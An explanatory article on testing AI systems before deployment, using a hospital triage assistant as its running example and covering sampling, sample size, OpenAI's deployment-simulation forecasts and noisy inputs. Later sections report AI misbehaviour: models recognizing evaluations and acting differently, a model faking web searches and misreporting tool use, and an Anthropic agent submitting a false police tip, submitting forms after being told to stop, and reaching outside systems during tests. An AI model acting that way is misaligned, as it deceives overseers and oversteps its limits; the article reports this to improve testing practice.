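# Testing AI systems before deployment on messy data, unfamiliar inputs and cases where experts disagree

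## What a pre-deployment test must show

A pre-deployment test helps an organisation decide whether to put an AI system into service, and for what uses. The system's maker may run the test, or a buyer such as a hospital. The tester collects inputs, records the system's outputs, and scores each one against a reference answer, called a reference label. The system may be a classifier that sorts images, a language model that answers questions, or an agent that carries out a task over many steps. The tester wants to learn how well the system will perform under its operating conditions, which are the inputs, users, equipment, places, period and workflow in place once people rely on it.

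Public benchmarks are at best a partial substitute for a pre-deployment test. Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, points out that researchers use a benchmark both as a common standard for comparing methods and as an imperfect model of the real world. A benchmark can rank methods reliably and still be a poor model of the clinic where one of them is deployed.

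An assistant that reads a patient's message might advise home care, a visit to a doctor within weeks, a visit within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now. This four-level scale comes from Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026). *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used it to test 12 language models on cases from five public collections, which include short case descriptions by clinicians and messages that patients had posted on Reddit. Under-triage, which is advice less urgent than the reference label, can delay care for a serious condition, while over-triage sends people to the emergency department who did not need to go.

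If the assistant gives the right advice on 95% of the test messages, the hospital would like to conclude that it will be right on about 95% of the messages its own patients send.

### From a score to performance in service

That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The test inputs resemble those in service.
2. The reference labels are right.
3. The system behaves in the test as it will in service.
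4. There are enough cases.

A test set that resembles the data a system will meet in use is harder to build than it looks. Researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard image collections for testing object recognition, following the original procedures closely. When they ran dozens of existing models on the new sets, accuracy fell by 3% to 15%. Groh attributes the drop to subtle changes in the data, and neither sampling error nor tuning to the old test sets appeared to explain it. If accuracy can differ that much between two sets built by the same procedure, it may well differ more between a set of tidy case descriptions and a hospital's actual inbox. Replaying recorded traffic from the service is one way to narrow the gap.

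Labels go wrong when they record something other than the right answer. GitHub, which hosts software code, scans that code for passwords and keys that developers have left in it by mistake, and its engineers tested a language model as a filter for false alarms. A dismissed alert is not a reliable label for a false alarm because, as GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* explains, a developer may also close an alert after replacing the password, after accepting the risk, or to get blocked work moving again. Similarly, for the triage assistant, the fact that a patient with chest pain stayed at home and recovered does not show that home care was the right advice.

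A system can also behave differently in a test than in use, even on the same cases. Linzmayer and colleagues gave each model the same 527 clear-cut cases in two formats. In one, the model picked one of the four levels; in the other, it replied to the patient. Claude Opus 4.7 under-triaged 7.1% of cases when picking a level and 25.6% in conversation. All 12 models under-triaged more often in conversation. A hospital using the level-picking test would have chosen Opus 4.7, which ranked first with 85.3% correct in that format but sixth in conversation. Some of the gap may come from how the conversational replies were judged, because another model, GPT-4.1, read the urgency out of them. It agreed with human readers on roughly 75% to 84% of a sample, about as well as two humans agreed with each other (73%), so misreading seems unlikely to explain the whole increase.

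Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, found that at least a quarter of 4,609 published studies had sample sizes below 30. A system that makes no mistakes on 30 cases could still be wrong nearly one time in ten.

Strength in one premise does not make up for weakness in another. For example, ten thousand cases with bad labels give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. GitHub drew a suitably modest conclusion from the test of its secret-detection filter. The filter cut false alarms by 95% on the test data, while the share of real secrets it caught stayed within a limit the team had set beforehand. The team took this as grounds for a controlled online trial, not as proof of how the filter would behave in every production scenario.

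### One message in four versions

"Resemble" can be defined more exactly in terms of a distribution, which is how often each kind of input, and each right answer to it, occurs. A clinic beside a university and a clinic beside a retirement village may receive the same kinds of message in very different proportions. If a system is moved from one to the other, there is a distribution shift, meaning that the distribution in service differs from the one in training or testing. There are several kinds of distribution shift.

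Four more terms are easy to confuse, and an example helps to distinguish them. A 61-year-old patient writes, "Since this morning my chest has felt tight, and it gets worse when I climb the stairs." In this example, every doctor on a panel would send the patient to the emergency department.

In one version, the patient mistypes half the words. This is noise, a defect in an input that leaves the right answer unchanged. Blur in a scan and an empty field in a form can also be noise. If the typing mistakes make the words about the stairs unreadable, a careful doctor might give different advice, in which case the input has lost information that mattered.

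In another version, the patient writes in a regional dialect that is absent from the assistant's training data. Nothing is wrong with the message, and a nurse from the region would understand it at once. But for this assistant it is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one of a kind that was rare or absent in the training or reference data. The same message would not be out-of-distribution for an assistant trained on plenty of the dialect. Groh gives an example from object recognition, a cow on a sandy beach. Cows and beaches are both common in training photographs but rarely appear together, and a model that has learned to associate hoofed animals on sand with camels misidentifies the cow.

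In a variation on this case, the patient is 41 and the tightness came on during an argument, lasted a minute and has gone. Two doctors say the patient should go to the emergency department, two say the patient should be seen within 48 hours and one says within weeks. This is a contested case, meaning that qualified experts, judging independently, give different answers. A case can be contested even if the spelling is perfect and the training data contains hundreds of similar messages. Contested cases are not rare. Linzmayer and colleagues had five emergency doctors rate each case, and of the 667 cases they kept, they put 217 into a separate set because the doctors disagreed so much.

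In the final example, the assistant receives the original message, clean and in standard English. It advises a visit within weeks and gives its confidence as 95%. Confidence is a number or phrase, such as "95%" or "almost certainly", that a system uses to indicate how likely its answer is to be right. If that advice is wrong, the single error does not show that the assistant's confidence is useless. A perfectly calibrated system is right on 95% of the answers it gives at 95% confidence, so it is still wrong on one in twenty of them. A tester therefore has to look at many such answers together.

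| Version of the message | What sets it apart | What a tester needs in order to spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled | A defect in the text | A clean copy, or a reader who can reconstruct one |
| Dialect | Its rarity in this system's training data | Knowledge of the training data |
| Splits the panel | Disagreement among doctors | Several independent judgements |
| Wrong at 95% confidence | The system's output | The answer, its confidence and a reference label |

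The categories overlap. A misspelled message in dialect may also divide the panel of doctors, and the assistant may answer it with great confidence. The categories should still be kept separate because they need different remedies, and correcting the spelling would not resolve the doctors' disagreement. High confidence on contested cases is a particular worry in medicine. Handler (2026), in *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, reports a 2025 study by McCoy and colleagues in which AI systems tended to commit strongly to an answer even when ambiguity was high.

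### How many cases are enough

The assistant could pass a test without a single failure and still have a true failure rate, p, above zero. If the n test cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester finds the p at which this chance is 5%, since a system with a higher failure rate would pass every case less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this is close to 3/n for more than about 30 cases.

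By the rule of three, if a system passes every case in a test, the highest true error rate compatible with that result at 95% certainty is about 3 divided by the number of cases. For 300 cases, that is 1%. At a hospital that receives 10,000 messages a month, a 1% failure rate would mean 100 failures a month, so passing all 300 cases is weaker evidence than it sounds. The rule has a long history in drug safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

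*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests that use prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. A model that gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 prompts has a 73.1% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, a suite of 313 such prompts. Cutting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest suite in the comparison had 2,100. A clean result is still worth reporting with its upper bound. At 95% confidence, no harmful replies in 520 prompts puts the rate below 0.57%, and none in 2,100 puts it below 0.14%.

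With a single failure in 300 cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%, and getting back to 1% takes roughly 475 cases in total with no further failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives an approximation for when failures are more numerous. If p̂ is the share of test cases that failed, and is small, the 95% interval is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂/n). For the 7.1% under-triage rate of Opus 4.7 on 527 cases, the margin is about 2.3 percentage points, and halving it would take four times as many cases.

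How much a test shows about a failure depends on the number of cases in which that failure could have happened. Say 5% of incoming messages describe emergencies, and the hospital tests the assistant on 300 messages chosen at random. About 15 will be emergencies. If the assistant catches all 15, the upper bound on its rate of missed emergencies is 18%, and a 1% bound would take around 6,000 random messages. The hospital needs fewer messages if it treats emergencies as a stratum, a defined group of cases that the tester samples and reports separately. Even large collections can have too few cases of the relevant kind. *AcuityBench* has 262 clear emergencies, but only three come from its synthetic patient-portal messages, arguably the source closest to a hospital's inbox, and a perfect score on three cases is compatible with a miss rate of 63%.

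A good average score can hide much worse performance on some groups. Groh describes an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial systems that classified gender from photographs of faces. Error rates were under 1% for men with light skin but as high as 35% for women with dark skin. The usual benchmarks consisted mostly of light-skinned faces, so good overall scores had not revealed this gap.

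This arithmetic addresses only the fourth premise and assumes the others hold. The cases must be a random draw from the operating conditions, but existing test cases often are not, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* notes. The cases must also be independent, so fifty rewordings of one message do not count as fifty cases. Finally, the tester must have been able to notice a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing harms in medical research, tells reviewers who see a report of "zero events" to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers followed and for how long.

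A test must also account for failures that nobody has thought of, as when the assistant takes a parent's message about a baby to be about the parent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) puts an upper bound on the probability that the next case will show a kind of failure the test has not yet found. The bound stays valid however long the test has been running, so the tester can check it after every case. The researchers tried the method in 1,000 simulated evaluations, each using 3,000 sessions drawn at random from a set of 4,961 software-engineering sessions. These had already been sorted by kind of failure, so the researchers could calculate the true probability exactly. An older estimate of this probability shows the intuition. It divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of cases so far. If many kinds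 have appeared only once, there are probably more that have not appeared yet.

### What clinical studies have tested on

A hospital may find little of the evidence it needs in published research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that of more than 500 clinical AI studies, only 5% used real clinical data, and nearly half used exam-style questions. The index credits this to the *State of Clinical AI* report of January 2026. Handler's account of that report traces the number to a review by Suhana Bedi and colleagues.

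The evidence in that review is older than the citations suggest. In *A Systematic Review of Testing and Evaluation of Healthcare Applications*, Bedi, Liu and colleagues searched PubMed and Web of Science for studies of language models in healthcare published between 1 January 2022 and 19 February 2024. They screened 749 studies and kept 519. The preprint came out in April 2024, and the journal version, *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, appeared online that October. At least one human reviewer, with GPT-4 as a second reader, categorized each study from its title and abstract, and the reviewers read the methods section only when they disagreed about a category. They may have misclassified some studies that used real records, though hardly enough to overturn the finding.

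More recent counts are higher. Chen and colleagues, whose search ran to September 2025, found real patient data in 1,048 of 4,609 studies, about 23%. Only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. In eye medicine, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* found real patient data in 24.1% of 187 studies, while another 25.7% gave too little detail to tell. The rise from 5% is probably partly real, but the reviews used different search rules and categories, so their figures can't be relied on to show a trend. The 5% figure is best read as describing the field up to February 2024, about 15 months after ChatGPT launched.

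One experiment in Handler's article suggests why exam questions are a poor stand-in for patients. Researchers altered standard multiple-choice medical questions so that the right choice became "none of the other answers". The questions required the same clinical reasoning as before, but accuracy dropped sharply across leading systems, in some cases by more than a third. The original scores evidently depended in part on the question format, and patients' messages don't come in that format.

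Published studies test messy inputs and confidence even less often. Bedi and colleagues found that 95.4% of the 519 studies they reviewed measured accuracy, while 14.8% measured robustness, which includes handling noise such as typing errors, and 1.2% measured calibration and uncertainty. The figure for calibration and uncertainty was 2.7% in the later ophthalmology review. In most cases, a hospital will have to run its own tests to learn when to trust an assistant's answer marked "95% sure".

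## Sampling the conditions a system will work in

A hospital that tests a triage assistant itself must first choose the test messages. Starting from a written description of the operating conditions is better than using last week's inbox, which is convenient but covers one week of one season and may hold only a few emergencies. In *The Challenge Dataset*, a December 2022 proposal for testing radiology software, Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues make this description the first step and note that testers often overlook it. Their description covers the setting, the patients and the task. The task matters because software that only orders a radiologist's queue needs a different test from software that makes the diagnosis.

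For the triage assistant, a description and its consequences might look like this:

| Operating condition | At this hospital | Consequence for the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Free text, sometimes with a photo | Include photos, or state that the result does not cover them |
| Users | Patients, and parents or carers writing for them | Record who wrote each message |
| Equipment | A phone app and a website | Draw from both |
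| Places | Six clinics | Draw from each clinic |
| Period | All year, day and night | Draw from twelve months of messages |
| Workflow | The advice goes straight to the patient | Test what patients do with it |

To turn this into a sampling plan, the hospital needs a list to draw from, usually its log of past messages. It divides the list into strata, such as emergencies and routine requests, decides how many cases to take from each, and draws them at random. It keeps a record of everything it excluded, because the test doesn't measure how the system performs on those cases.

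The hospital must also choose whether to sample messages or patients. One patient with a chronic illness may send forty messages a year, while most send one or two. A random sample of messages will include many from that patient, and its error rate will be per message. If the hospital wants to know how errors are distributed across patients, it should pick patients at random and then take one message from each.

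### Uniform and enriched samples

In a uniform sample, every case in the traffic is equally likely to be selected, so the sample's error rate directly estimates the error rate in service. But rare cases appear in the sample only as often as they do in the traffic, so most of the testing effort goes into routine ones.

An enriched sample contains a higher share of rare or dangerous cases than the traffic does. It reveals more failures for the same effort, but overstates how often they happen. Suppose 95% of messages are routine and 5% are rare, and the hospital tests 500 of each. The assistant gets 2% of the routine cases wrong (10 errors) and 20% of the rare ones (100 errors). The raw error rate is 110 out of 1,000, or 11%, which would be the hospital's actual rate only if half of its messages were rare.

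Reweighting corrects this. The tester multiplies the error rate in each stratum, e, by that stratum's share of real traffic, w, and adds up the results:

estimated rate in service = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

Here the overall error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.9% + 1.0% = 2.9%. The rare messages are 5% of the traffic but produce about a third of the errors, so the hospital should report the error rate for each stratum as well as the total.

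Enrichment makes the estimate of the overall error rate slightly less precise and the estimate for rare cases much more precise. With 500 cases of each kind, the 95% margin of error around the 2.9% overall rate is about 1.2 percentage points, compared with about 1.0 for a uniform sample of 1,000. But the uniform sample would contain only around 50 rare cases, so the margin around their 20% error rate would be 11 points instead of 3.5.

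The correction depends on the weights. If rare messages are really 10% of traffic, the same test results imply an error rate of 3.8%. The hospital can estimate the weights from a uniform sample, which takes fairly little work because someone only has to sort those messages by kind, without working out the right advice for each. The cases within each stratum must also be drawn at random. If a doctor picks the 500 most awkward rare messages from memory, the hospital can't use the results to calculate the error rate for rare messages in general, since nobody knows how much more awkward the chosen ones are.

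### An enriched set for one hospital's X-rays

Hand-picked cases are still worth having, because they can expose failures that an average would hide. Sanayei and colleagues built such a set at Trillium Health Partners, a group of hospitals in Mississauga, Ontario. The hospitals were considering a commercial product that marks chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, so that radiologists can read the abnormal ones first. A "challenge dataset", as the team called it, takes five steps:

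1. Decide what the system is for.
2. List the kinds of unusual case that could cause trouble.
3. Work out how many images of each kind the test needs.
4. Collect the images and have radiologists confirm the right answers.
5. Run the system, calculate its error rates, and have a radiologist go through the mistakes.

The number of images in step 3 depends on the lowest performance the hospital would accept. The finished set of 410 images combined the 250 most recent X-rays, which served as an approximate uniform sample, with 160 that the team chose. The chosen images included poor-quality images, critical or unusual findings, and images with a single abnormality. Another 40 of the 160 showed a collapsed lung, half of them with a chest tube in place. Doctors use these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so a system may have learned to detect the tube instead of the collapse.

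The developer had reported a sensitivity, the share of abnormal X-rays the system caught, of 95.9%. On the 250 recent images, sensitivity was 75.2%. Specificity, the share of normal X-rays it correctly passed, was 82.9%, compared with a reported 93.4%. Sensitivity fell to between 50% and 52.5% on critical, unusual and solitary findings. These groups are small, but even for the 20 unusual images, the upper end of the 95% interval is about 73%, far below the reported 95.9%. The radiologist who reviewed the errors found that the product and three other models trained on public data had missed an obvious case of air in the centre of the chest, which can require emergency surgery.

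Apart from the poor-quality images, all the chosen images were abnormal, so testing on them could reveal missed findings but not false alarms. A hospital worried about false alarms would have to add difficult normal images.

Sanayei and colleagues estimate that a hospital can gather such a set at a rate of about 1% of its yearly volume. At Trillium, which takes about 40,000 chest X-rays a year, radiologists flagging cases as they came up would have collected over 80% of the set in six months. A small clinic needs just as many test images, and at that rate one that takes 4,000 X-rays a year would need about ten years to collect 400. Small clinics with similar patients and equipment might do better to pool their cases.

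### Replaying real conversations

A developer with millions of users can afford a uniform sample large enough to contain fairly rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, introduced a method called Deployment Simulation, which uses past conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The full account is by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The method has five steps:

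1. Draw user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete what follows.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has recorded before.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehavior, old and new, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
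5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate and self-harm, and nine concerned behavior such as lying about tool use or inventing facts. Most were rare. With GPT-5.4, the most common was inventing facts, at 322 per 100,000 replies, and several categories stayed below 10.

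Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. The first assumes that each rate will stay the same as the previous model's. The second uses "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, which OpenAI already relied on for launch decisions. This is an enriched sample with unknown weights, so failure rates on it can differ greatly from real ones. GPT-5.2 produced disallowed sexual content on 3.9% of the challenging prompts, more than 40 times its rate of 0.089% in real replies. To turn such results into forecasts, the team fitted a curve relating the scores of three earlier models to their real rates. The curve did poorly where the prompts produced no failures. For help with non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 scored 0% on the challenging prompts, from which the curve gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and Deployment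 Simulation had forecast 12.0.

### How good the forecasts were

The team registered three hypotheses in advance. The main one, that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change, failed. The simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score over all 20 was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The second was that the simulation would beat the Challenging Prompts, which it did in six of the nine categories where a comparison was possible (p = 0.047). The team does not count this result as confirmation because it corrected an error in that baseline after seeing the outcomes. The third, that no new kind of misbehavior would appear in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, held up.

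The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and revised them on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. It tested the revised forecasts, which were not quite the ones a developer would have had on launch day.

Williams and colleagues attribute the failure of the main hypothesis to GPT-5.4 misbehaving about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which makes a prediction of "no change" hard to beat. The simulation came closer than that prediction in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Developers most need to know about these larger changes, but they learn which rates changed only after release.

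The simulation looks more useful for forecasting whether a rate will go up or down. Over three releases, the team could compare it with the Challenging Prompts on 13 large changes. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, and the prompts for 7. With small changes included, the simulation's lead was much narrower, at 20 of 27 correct against 16.

OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so assuming no change would have been off by a factor of about three. Calculator hacking also provides the best evidence for step 3. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team's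 automated search found it when later run on a simulation of that release. This is one success with a fairly common behavior, and Williams and colleagues call it limited evidence.

To locate the source of the errors, the team had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real traffic. The model and the traffic were then the same as in service, so any remaining difference in rates had to come from the test environment. Next, the team compared these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 traffic, so that only the traffic differed. The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the software generating replies in the test differed from the software in production, and says it has since fixed this.

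This finding probably applies to other systems. For example, a hospital can test an assistant on a perfectly representative sample of messages and still get a misleading result if the assistant can't access the medication list it will have once deployed.

Rates also drifted within a single release. In the median category, they varied more from week to week than between releases, although changes to the model's instructions during the release may explain part of this. The team concluded that it should probably have used only the most recent traffic. A hospital faces a harder choice, because a sample from the last six weeks may be up to date but leave out flu season.

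### Models that recognize a test

Real traffic has a further advantage over invented cases because a language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and may behave differently as a result. Willison (2025) quotes an example from the document Anthropic published with its model Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had tested the model on three extreme scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. The model showed many clear signs of recognizing these as tests, and Anthropic chose not to report the full results because it did not trust them to represent the model's behavior in a real situation.

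To measure how recognizable different tests are, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For conventional tests of coding, mathematics and safety, the share was 98.9% to 100%. These tests were often recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

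A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the team also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that someone was testing its alignment. The model made such remarks in 26.8% of cases in one set of tests for deceptive behavior, compared with 0.018% in real traffic and 0.007% in the simulation. It made none in the coding and mathematics tests, although it could identify nearly all of them as tests when asked.

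This is a reason to test the triage assistant on real patient messages, with their digressions and missing details, rather than on tidy descriptions that end in "What is the appropriate level of care?"

### What past traffic leaves out

Even a huge uniform sample usually misses very rare failures. OpenAI says the lowest failure rate its method can measure is about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. A tester who wants to find it must oversample situations that make it more likely and then, if possible, reweight the results to correct for the oversampling. OpenAI therefore kept its adversarial tests for rare and severe harms.

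Past traffic also cannot represent uses that do not exist yet. Users may bring new kinds of requests to a more capable model or a new tool. A hospital introducing its first assistant has no conversations to replay. It has messages that patients sent to nurses, but people may well write differently to a machine. One remedy is to start with a small group of users, study what they send, and update the sample before releasing the system more widely.

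Privacy also limits what can be sampled. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow the company to use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details first. It left out business customers, temporary chats and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining conversations. In a hospital, removing identifying details can also change the case. Without the patient's age or the date of a recent operation, a doctor might no longer be able to determine the right advice.

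Privacy also keeps the best data away from outside testers. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examined WildChat as a possible substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. OpenAI's researchers had newer models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for recent private traffic. Using the WildChat estimates to pick which of two models would show less of a given kind of misbehavior gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

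That is better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old, but it is an average, and errors were about 37 times larger in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll singled out than in the others. These six, which include misreporting what a tool did, mostly arise when a model uses tools or carries out longer tasks. WildChat contains little of that kind of work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. An outside tester could reasonably use such a collection to test a chatbot, but should not rely on it to test an agent.

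### Silent running

A hospital can get closer to real conditions through silent running, in which the assistant processes each case as it arrives in the live inbox, but neither staff nor patients see its answers. The hospital stores the answers and later compares them with reference labels.

Silent running can reveal problems that a replay of old records would miss. A patient's record may look complete today because a nurse added a test result the morning after the message arrived. The assistant would see that result in a replay but not in service. Silent running also shows how often the connection to the records system fails and whether answers arrive quickly enough to be useful.

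If the hospital uses the nurses' decisions as labels, it measures how often the assistant agrees with the nurses, including on cases where they were wrong. Those decisions are at least independent of the assistant's answers, because nobody has seen them. It is better to have doctors review a random sample of messages from each of the assistant's four levels of urgency. If they review only the messages it marked as emergencies, they won't find the emergencies it missed.

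If a hospital receives 10,000 messages a month and 5% are emergencies, a month of silent running would yield about 500 emergencies. The hospital should decide beforehand what to do if the assistant flags an emergency that the nurses have overlooked. Stepping in changes the outcome of that case, which affects the comparison, but few hospitals would ignore a possible heart attack to avoid this.

The patient never sees the assistant's reply, so the test covers only a first answer, not the conversation that would have followed. It also cannot show whether the patient would have understood the advice or acted on it.

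### Users as part of the conditions

That last gap can be very large. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) reports a randomized study of 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read a description of a patient, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and imagined being in that situation at home. They then chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they suspected. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

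Participants in three groups could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used its usual methods, mostly internet searches or its own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
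| Participants with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Participants with a model chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

The transcripts suggest that some of the models' knowledge was lost during the conversations, before the participants made their choice. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important information. In 7 of those, the participant supplied more later. The models made mistakes too. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

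Participants then had to pick out the good suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and about a third of these were relevant. The participants' final lists were hardly better, with 38.7% of the conditions relevant, which suggests that they could not tell the good suggestions from the bad.

The hospital needs to test with people rather than with a language model playing the patient. When Bean and colleagues used simulated patients, the models under test scored higher than they did with people, and the results were only weakly related to those from the human study. Scores on medical exam questions on the same topics were also a poor guide to how the models performed with people. The hospital should choose participants as carefully as it chooses messages, and include older patients and poor readers.

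These numbers may not apply directly to an assistant in 2026. The participants were acting out a written scenario, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or worse. The three models are also several generations old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But a hospital can find out only by testing them with people, and the three models' scores when tested alone did not reveal the problem.

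### Tests that act on real systems

A test on live systems can itself do harm, particularly if the AI being tested is an agent that can click, type and send. In October 2026 Anthropic reported several such cases. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) describes one in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, filled in the tip form and sent it. In the tip, the sender claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, but according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page did not describe a suspect.

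The testers had barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things and sending anything that could do damage. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Anthropic described the impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

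Part of the explanation is that the testers chose the webpages at random. Random sampling is good practice because it includes pages that nobody would have thought of, but on the live web it will eventually include one where a made-up entry matters. A list of forbidden actions is a weak safeguard here because its writer has to foresee every kind of page. A list of permitted actions would have been safer, such as one that let Claude read pages and fill in forms but blocked every submission at the network level.

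Search Engine Journal describes other cases in which instructions and practice copies failed. One research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In another test, testers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several times, expecting one more confirmation page.

Testers may also be wrong about whether a test is sealed off. In July, Anthropic began reviewing records of its cybersecurity evaluations, and stopped all such evaluations the same day after finding records in which Claude may have reached the internet. It searched roughly 141,000 records of tests that might have had internet access and found three cases of unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In September, it reported that this search had missed a set of records containing a fourth case, from January.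 By October, it had cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Cutting off access makes a test safer but less like the service, and OpenAI's largest forecasting errors came from such differences in environment. Williams and colleagues tried a compromise for coding agents. Using about 120,000 records of agents at work inside OpenAI, they had a second language model simulate the agent's tools, so that a command to delete a file or send a request produced a plausible response but had no real effect. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulator access to the original record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network services.

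The team then showed a third model one real and one simulated run and asked it to pick the real one. The model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it used all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing. A hospital could build a similar simulation for an assistant that books appointments, using a copy of the booking system with invented patients. The simulation will be least reliable where the new agent does something its predecessor never did, because the original record then contains little evidence of how the real tools would have responded.

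## Noisy and incomplete inputs

Real traffic contains plenty of messy inputs, but a single message often has several defects, and the tester has no clean version to compare it with. If the triage assistant gives the wrong advice on a misspelled, rambling message, the cause may be the spelling, the rambling or a hard medical question. To separate these causes, a tester can take a case with a known right answer and add one defect at a time.

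The hospital first lists the defects it expects:

| Defect | Example | Where to find real ones | How to make artificial ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor and image faults | Blurred photo of a rash | Photos that staff asked patients to retake | Blur, darken or compress a good photo |
| Typing and transcription errors | "chest pian" | Unedited messages; recordings with their transcripts | Swap neighboring letters; add street noise to a recording and transcribe it |
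| Missing fields | Empty medication list | Records as they stood when the message arrived | Delete a field from a complete record |
| Irrelevant material | A paragraph about parking | Long messages in which a doctor has marked what matters | Insert a passage from another message |
| Contradictory documents | An old list includes a drug that a later letter stopped | Records that staff have since corrected | Add an outdated copy beside the current one |

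Real examples of noisy inputs can be hard to find because people tend to throw them away. An archive may hold only the retaken photo, for instance. For speech, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, built a test of voice agents entirely from human recordings, which they labelled for five kinds of disfluency, including hesitations and false starts. When testers add noise to a recording, *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) recommends documenting the room and microphone effects already present, since a recording with an echo is not a clean starting point.

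*Personalizing Prostate Cancer Education for Patients Using an EHR-Integrated LLM Agent* (2024) reports that clinicians who tried out a chatbot for prostate cancer patients warned of manual errors, confusing abbreviations and missing data in health records. Testers can't create realistic missing data by deleting fields at random, because real gaps have causes. An empty allergy field, for example, may mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked.

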